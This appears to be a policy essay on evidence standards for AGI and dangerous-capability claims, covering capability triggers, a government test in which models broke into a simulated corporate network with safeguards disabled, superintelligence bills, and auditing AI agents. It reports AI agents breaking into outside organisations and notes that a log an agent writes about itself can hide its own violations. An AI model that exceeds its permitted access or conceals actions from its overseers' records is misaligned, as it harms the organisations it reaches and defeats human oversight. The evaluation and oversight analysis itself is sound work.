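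Repealing a law can be hard in practice because agencies and companies get used to it. Legislators can make it easier by giving the law an end date. But some harms are permanent. Once a developer publishes a powerful model's parameters, nobody can recall all the copies, so testing should come before publication.

### Triggers without the word "AGI"

To use the rule, an official has to estimate *L*. This is almost impossible for a claim as vague as "AGI has arrived", but easier for a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks. A *capability trigger*, which is a policy that takes effect when a system shows a specified ability at a specified level, also avoids the dispute over definitions that led Kapoor and Narayanan to argue for ignoring declarations of AGI.

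OpenAI uses a trigger of this kind for hacking. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI said that early test results were too strong to rule out this level, and it expanded its testing of safeguards. Acting without proof was sensible because extra testing is a much smaller burden than a wave of successful attacks.

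Anthropic has said it also hoped thresholds would help create agreement. For example, if one of its models could help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. Because the threshold names a specific ability, they would know what to check.

Triggers also have weaknesses. They cover only the abilities somebody thought to list, and a poor test can miss an ability the system has. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a score can depend on the harness, and the choice of harness could likewise lead testers to underestimate a dangerous ability.

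### A test of the hacking trigger

In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a test that is directly relevant to OpenAI's trigger. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that building the network took five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

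GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its predecessor took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Henry de Zoete, the head of the institute, said he and his colleagues had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

The result has three main caveats. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, because the institute had disabled their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

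Disabling the safeguards was the right way to find out what the models can do, because anyone who stole a model could disable them too. The other two caveats are more serious. A real security team might have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours, and it is hard to know how much the head start helped.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be luck, because a model that succeeded only three times in four would succeed 12 times in a row about 3% of the time. But all 12 runs were on one network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on others.

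The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. That seems reasonable, although the evidence comes from a simulation and part of OpenAI's definition concerns real systems. The evidence is enough to justify cheap precautions. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences now, and stronger defences would help against human hackers even if the test exaggerated the models' abilities.

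The result also shows how quickly a correct statement about missing evidence can become outdated. In April 2026, the institute had reported the first success by any model on an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. A regulator who decided that month to wait for evidence of attacks on well-defended networks would have had it by December, before one who had asked for a year to prepare would have been ready.

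### Acting on what a company expects

OpenAI's trigger depends on tests of an existing model, while Anthropic has one that can also depend on a forecast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, automated research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to, say, a larger supply of chips.

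In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its prospectus for selling shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, cites the company's explanation that it had judged by the models it expected to build and by how fast its work was advancing overall, not by what its existing models had shown. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said in a technical document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

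A good reason to let a trigger depend on expectations is that waiting for observed proof could use up the time the trigger was meant to provide. If AI is speeding up its own development, the next models may already be in training by the time anyone has measured the acceleration.

But the statement is a promise claim, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an expectation as they could a test. Anthropic also has mixed incentives. Securities law penalises companies for misleading investors in a prospectus, which is a reason to be careful, but investors might pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. METR's assessment makes the claim more believable, but it used Anthropic's data. On November 6, Cotra had concluded from that assessment that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Her view adds little independent evidence because she works with METR, although she had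 no part in the assessment.

Anthropic also controls the trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary and lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is understandable when the technology changes so fast, and the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. However, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the risk reports and plans introduced in the February version still rely largely on the company's own reporting. A government that wanted to attach legal duties to such a threshold would need to write its own definition and have someone other than the company decide when the company had met it.

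### What laws and bills require

American legislators have used the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" without saying how anyone should test for them.

| Law or bill | Term | What makes its main duties apply | Test for the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual defence act, section 1535 (law, 2025) | AGI | The act itself orders the Pentagon to write a policy | None, and no definition |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed 2025) | Artificial superintelligence | The computing power used to train a system | None, but officials would gather evidence |
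| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed 2026) | Artificial superintelligence | The pause would start without a finding, while the ban depends on the definition | None in the sponsors' summary |

The defence act calls only for a policy and a report, so leaving AGI undefined does little harm. The two bills would have much larger effects.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It would require developers to submit any system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations for government testing. Anyone who released such a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, as critics of such thresholds have pointed out, but it is far easier to measure than general intelligence.

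The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that someone could "easily" modify to have all three characteristics would also count. This wording would give officials a lot of room for judgement, but the definition mainly sets what they would study, not who must submit to testing. Officials would also have to prepare options for Congress, possibly including nationalisation, if superintelligence "seems likely to arise", though the bill does not say how likely it must be.

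The bill is mostly process regulation, meant to produce the evidence that later decisions would need. Its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's weakest part is its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", which covers any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that answered in English when told to use French would qualify. If officials counted such cases, their statistics would greatly overstate the danger of AI.

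Sanders and Casar's proposed ban needs much stronger evidence because its penalties are severe and some of its effects would be permanent. They announced it on September 3, the day OpenAI launched Astra (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Sanders based his argument partly on AI companies' admissions that they might lose control of their systems.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban more than press reports suggested. It would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that merely matched people would be AGI by most definitions, so the bill would ban AGI as well. Chen and colleagues argue that today's language models already have human-level intelligence, and if an official accepted that argument, the ban might even cover products now on sale. The bill's new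 agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a developer that later proved the official wrong might have to train its system again from scratch.

The imaginary system from the discussion of definitions beat the median skilled adult on 80 of 100 tasks but needed a supervisor at work. It might well count as superintelligent under the Sanders and Casar bill, which mentions only "a broad range" of tasks, but probably not under Hawley and Blumenthal's, which also requires autonomy.

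The sponsors could reply that superintelligence might destroy humanity, so even a small chance of that justifies a ban. This is a serious argument for the temporary pause, which would end once the new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. It is a weaker argument for leaving out a test for superintelligence, because an agency with no agreed way to recognise it could ban a harmless system and miss a dangerous one.

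Another approach is to make developers prove that a system is safe before they may build it. A March 2026 draft bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. They want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and strong public support. This would protect people if the danger is real. But nobody has said how broad the consensus must be, and a determined minority could prevent one for decades, as the tobacco industry's scientists tried to do.

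## What evidence should evaluators, funders and regulators require?

The claims by Markram, Eon and OpenAI left key terms undefined, as did the call for "broad scientific consensus" on superintelligence. A good standard would require people to define such terms before money or law depends on them.

Some of these recommendations come from published proposals, mostly for AI agents and safety rules. The ranking of evidence, the way it is matched to decisions, and nearly all the advice to funders are inferences from the cases, and nobody has tried them out.

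### Pinning down the claim

The most useful proposal is in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which imagines a firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this, because the firm hasn't said what period the claim covers or what counts as approval. Zhao and colleagues rewrite the claim to cover emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a written policy. The firm would then be claiming that a person approved each recipient and attachment beforehand, in a system the agent doesn't control.

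They call a claim *auditable* when someone has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records that would settle the question, which the auditor must be able to get, and who writes them
- the rule for deciding

An auditor would reject the claim "Our agent is safe" before opening any logs. If a claim passes this first check, the records may support it, contradict it or leave it undecidable. If it is undecidable, the auditor names the missing record. In the example, the agent's chat window logged a person's confirmation of one email, but the approval system had no matching entry. If that system's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm had lost an hour of the approval log. Zhao and colleagues would report this loss as a record-keeping fault, not as a violation.

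Supporting a claim about "every email" is much harder than contradicting it, because the auditor also needs evidence that no other emails exist. If the agent writes the only log, that log would look the same whether the agent obeyed the policy or broke it and left out the entry. An auditor who reads only that log can therefore never safely answer "supported". Digital signatures protect the entries in a log but can't reveal missing ones. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries. A tamper-evident log that the agent's harness kept about itself exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

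The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's enzyme search. The company's logs could show that people had guided the agents heavily, but the logs alone could not rule this out.

The paper applies its method to six common claims. The table gives four of them.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Run records that identify the model, tools and controls, and match the documented versions | Whether the documentation covers all the system's controls |
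| Every external action is logged | The agent's log, matched both ways against a record the agent doesn't write | Actions that bypassed both records |
| A person approves every external message | A prior approval of each message and its details, in a separate system | What the person understood |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | Named versions, a rerun, and scores for each data source beside those of a trivial rule | Whether the result holds in a new setting |

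The last row is closest to a claim about intelligence. On the team's own benchmark, a set of rules for spotting agents with unnecessary permissions scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, with scores from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six data sources. A trivial rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601. Anyone judging a capability claim should ask for a comparison with a trivial rule like this one. The same kind of comparison made the fly brain model's 95% look less impressive.

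Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, and it mostly concerns whether agents follow written policies. Claims about intelligence usually concern averages. One failed task doesn't contradict "beats the median adult at most tasks", so the deciding rule needs a pass mark and enough trials to tell whether the system has met it. If a system has a true failure rate *f*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without failing is

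$$(1-f)^n$$

An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below 10% needs 29 trials without a failure. The number rises to 299 for a failure rate below 1% and 2,995 for one below 0.1%. If one trial fails, the evaluator needs 46 trials instead of 29 to show a rate below 10%. A company that tries its system on 30 jobs therefore cannot support a claim of 99% reliability, even if all 30 go well.

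### The claim record

Other recent proposals add items missing from Zhao and colleagues' list. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) evaluates a "configured system", meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards, and gives each piece of evidence an expiry date. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) breaks its own legal argument into separate claims and states what would prove false those most open to challenge. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) would require people who record a decision to state what the record does not establish.

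Combining these with ideas from the disputes over AGI gives a record short enough to fill in before a test.

| Entry | What to write | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claimant's exact words, and whether they concern an existing system, a future one or a match with a brain | Inference |
| System | Version, harness, tools and human help | Srivastava; Kalkar and colleagues |
| Definition | The ability, and the people or animals for comparison | Aguilera Briones |
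| Test and pass mark | Tasks, number of trials and required score, agreed before the first run | Zhao and colleagues; Srivastava |
| Refuting result | A result that would make the claimant withdraw the claim | *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* |
| Records | Which logs exist, who writes them and who may read them | Zhao and colleagues |
| Interests | What the claimant and the tester gain from each verdict | Aguilera Briones |
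| Limits | What a pass would not show | Zhao and colleagues; *Record Sufficiency* |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that would cancel the finding sooner | Srivastava |

Nobody could fill in this record for an "AGI era", but a developer could for a narrower claim. For example, OpenAI might say that Astra, in the version and harness that customers buy and without human help, does at least as well as the median office worker on 80% of tasks from ten named occupations. Testers would then draw 100 such tasks at random. A score of 88 or more would support the claim, and 72 or less would refute it. Anything in between would leave it undecided, because a system whose true rate was exactly 80% would usually score in that range by chance. A developer could narrow the undecided range by paying for more tasks.

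### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest and lists the decisions each can usually support. Both the ranking and these pairings are inferences from the cases.

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | Main doubts left | Decisions it can usually support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, such as a video or launch event | That the system can't do the task at all | Chosen examples, hidden help | Asking for a claim record, arranging a test |
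| Developer's report, with scores and settings | That the demonstration was a single lucky example | Leaked answers, the best of many runs | Cheap precautions, a small grant |
| Outside test on held-out items | Memorised answers, selective reporting | Luck, the harness, what produced the score | A pilot in one department, a duty to report failures |
| Independent repetition with ablations and controls | One tester's mistake, credit for the wrong part | Whether the test resembles the job | The next stage of a large grant, a renewable licence |
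| Sustained performance in real work, with outsiders keeping records | A gap between the test and the job | Rare failures, other jobs, later versions | Costly programmes, permanent laws |

The ranks are a rough guide to how much a result should raise the odds on a claim. They don't replace comparing probability with cost and loss, and several kinds of evidence don't fit them neatly. A computer-checked proof comes from the developer, but outsiders can verify it within a day, so it is stronger than most outside tests. Admissions against a developer's own interest, such as Eon's that its fly's visual system was largely decorative, also deserve more trust than their rank suggests.

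The ranking also conflates who ran a test with what the test ruled out. Srivastava separates similar questions by giving one grade for the independence of evidence and another for how well a safeguard has been shown to work. A developer's thorough experiment can be more informative than an outsider's careless one, as Shiu and colleagues' shuffled-wiring control showed.

Officials shouldn't wait for the top rank of evidence when the claimed ability is dangerous. Sustained performance at hacking real companies would be strong evidence, but the damage would already have happened. The evidence required should depend as much on whether a decision can be reversed as on how much it costs. Publishing a model's parameters costs little but can't be undone, so it calls for independent evidence of safety. A developer's own worrying test result can justify a two-week delay, even an expensive one.

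### Evaluators

An evaluator should agree on the claim record with the developer before seeing any results, much as Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to settle the deciding rule first. The rest of the procedure concerns what to run and what to publish:

1. Test in at least two harnesses, one that is the same for every developer and one that matches what customers get. Report the scores separately.
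2. Publish every run, including abandoned ones, with the number of items, the margin of error and the cost.
3. Include a trivial rule or a deliberately broken version of the system, to show what score requires no ability.
4. Give a verdict of supported, contradicted or undecided. If undecided, say what evidence would settle it.

The EU officially backs much of this. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists ways to show that a test is sound, such as using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training and rerunning tests under different conditions. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) organises similar advice by stage, from designing a test to documenting it.

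When each setting is run only once, as under ARC Prize's policy, readers learn little about how much scores vary by chance, even if every run is published. ARC Prize spent about $358,500 on its twelve Astra runs. For the same money, it could have run Astra at maximum effort eight times in each harness. Readers would have learned how much those scores vary, but much less about the other effort levels. A sensible compromise would be to run every setting once and repeat only the one the developer advertises.

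### Funders

A funder usually has to judge a machine that doesn't exist, so it depends more on the quality of its reviewers. It should publish their names only when it announces its decision, so that applicants can't lobby them beforehand. About half the reviewers should be able to judge the central scientific claim, and the rest should come from outside the field, to avoid both the credulity of the Human Brain Project's jury and Lighthill's excessive doubt. The funder should also ask the applicants' colleagues, in confidence, how likely they think the applicants are to keep their main promise.

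Funders should then release the money in stages. For a brain simulation, successive stages could require the tests of neural activity, behaviour and lesions, each with its control. People who did not build the simulation should run these tests.

Gates will sometimes stop good projects. If a funder gave €100 million each to 100 proposals, of which ten could succeed, it would spend €10 billion, or €1 billion per success. If it first spent only €20 million of each project's €100 million, and the gate then let through nine of the ten workable projects and 18 of the 90 hopeless ones, it would spend €4.16 billion for nine successes, or about €460 million each. The funder would lose one good project but save €5.84 billion, which could pay for many more first stages. If few other good proposals exist, losing that project matters more, and the gate should be easier to pass.

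Plans will change, so funders need a measure of success that still applies when they do. A funder can keep a list of the project's promises and let nobody reword or delete them. When the plan changes, the funder marks the old promise as met, failed or abandoned, with a date and a reason, and adds the new one below. The final reviewers score every entry. With such a list, the Human Brain Project's final reviewers would have had to record what happened to the simulated brain.

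### Regulators, and what the law already allows

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check that its developer is complying with the AI Act when the documents the office has obtained are insufficient. This power doesn't extend to judging whether a model is AGI.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets European Commission officials, once an evaluation is justified, request everything a company's own employees can reach, including source code and the model's parameters. They can also make the company switch off logging that would track their tests. When they appoint outside experts, they must consider whether each has had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects independence, but it could count against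 the reviewers with the most experience, such as METR.

The EU's Code of Practice adds outside evaluation before any dispute arises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act.

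In the United States, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires yearly audits, also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones that a developer makes in good faith. A false claim to have built AGI wouldn't break that rule unless it also misled people about the risk or about the company's safety framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists the fines, which are small for a law that covers companies with revenue above $500 million.

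| | EU AI Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| When outsiders may look | To check compliance or investigate systemic risk | Every year from 2028 |
| What they may see | As much as employees can, including parameters | Unredacted materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Test of independence | Officials weigh shared ownership, staff and recent contracts | No financial interest either way, and no pay that depends on the result |
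| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million at first, then $3 million per violation |

California's law relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check them, and says the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In Congress, negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Three House members had released only an outline of another bill by November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan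 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Europe's powers are new and largely untried. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into outside organisations, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

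Access alone may resolve little while companies choose their own criteria. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a public system of categories for disclosing decisions such as what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Companies could still decide as they liked, but outsiders could compare their decisions.

A fairly narrow rule could close the gap for claims of general intelligence. A company that uses such a claim to win a public contract, subsidy, licence or exemption would have to file a claim record and accept an outside test. Officials would ignore claims that nobody was asking them to act on.

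Each finding should carry a date as well as the limits that Kalkar and colleagues propose. Srivastava suggests listing what each piece of evidence depends on, so that an update invalidates only the results it affects. If a developer gave its customer-service agent a new payment tool, for example, testers would repeat the tests that involve money and keep the translation results.

### Three cases under the standard

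The table applies the claim record and the ranking to the three main cases.

| | Human Brain Project | Eon's fly | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A simulated human brain within ten years of 2009 | "A real uploaded animal" | An "AGI era" |
| Missing from the claim | A test of function and dated stages | The level of uploading, and a test of brain and body together | A definition, a pass mark and tests of breadth |
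| Refuting result | No such simulation by 2019 | Equally good behaviour with shuffled wiring, or wiring from several animals | Failure to match the median adult across tasks chosen in advance |
| Claimant's interests | A very large grant | Publicity and investment | Sales and investment |
| Best evidence for the whole claim | None | Demonstration | None, since nobody tested the full range of abilities |
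| Best evidence for a narrower claim | Published models of small pieces of brain | Experiments on two circuits of the fly brain | Outside test on unpublished puzzle games |
| Verdict | Contradicted | Contradicted as a copy of one animal, undecided as a working fly brain | Undecided as AGI, supported for learning unfamiliar puzzle games |
| Decision the evidence could support | Funding for an atlas and tools, with a small simulation project behind stage gates | A small grant for the missing controls | Security precautions and paid pilots |

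These results are weak evidence for the standard because its rules are partly based on the same cases. A fairer test would be to fill in records for the next 20 major announcements, publish the verdicts, and count both kinds of mistake a few years later.

The standard should also apply to sceptics' claims. If test results expired after three months, the very low ARC-AGI-3 scores from spring 2026 would no longer have been valid by the time Astra launched.

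### Cost, secrecy, gaming and speed

Outside testing would be expensive for a small company. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year, and few start-ups could afford Astra's puzzle runs. But completing the claim record might take an afternoon, and only costly or lasting decisions need the more expensive evidence. ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 for each new verified high score from an open-source system. A public fund could also reimburse testing for claims that officials want to act on, since a few hundred thousand euros is a small expense when a billion euros depends on the result.

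The law can accommodate companies' legitimate secrets. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on company premises and limit the notes they take. Developers must also describe and justify any redactions in the published version, as far as secrecy allows. If a decisive record is withheld even from the evaluator, the verdict should be "undecided", much as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

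A fixed pass mark gives developers a target to train for. ARC Prize limits this by barring companies from using its evaluations as a development tool and by releasing a new version of its benchmark roughly every year. Testers can also draw each exam at random from a large pool. A company might still choose an easy claim, pass the test and advertise a grander claim. ARC Prize allows its badge only beside verified scores, and a regulator could require any advertisement that mentions a test to quote the claim record. These measures won't stop developers from training on tasks that resemble the test, which is another reason to value performance in real work.

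The hardest objection to answer is that new models may appear faster than reviewers can finish evaluating them. Longer evaluations let testers fix mistakes and design better tests, but they tie up a developer's staff and can delay a release. Officials can take precautions that impose little burden while they wait for results. In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market if it has initial evidence of a serious danger and a breach of the AI Act.

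Evaluators can also do much of the work before a model exists. In the AI Security Institute's hacking test, for instance, building the network took far longer than a typical run. Governments that pay for such tests in advance can get an answer soon after a claim appears. Those tests will cover only the abilities somebody expected, so testers will still need time to examine unexpected ones.
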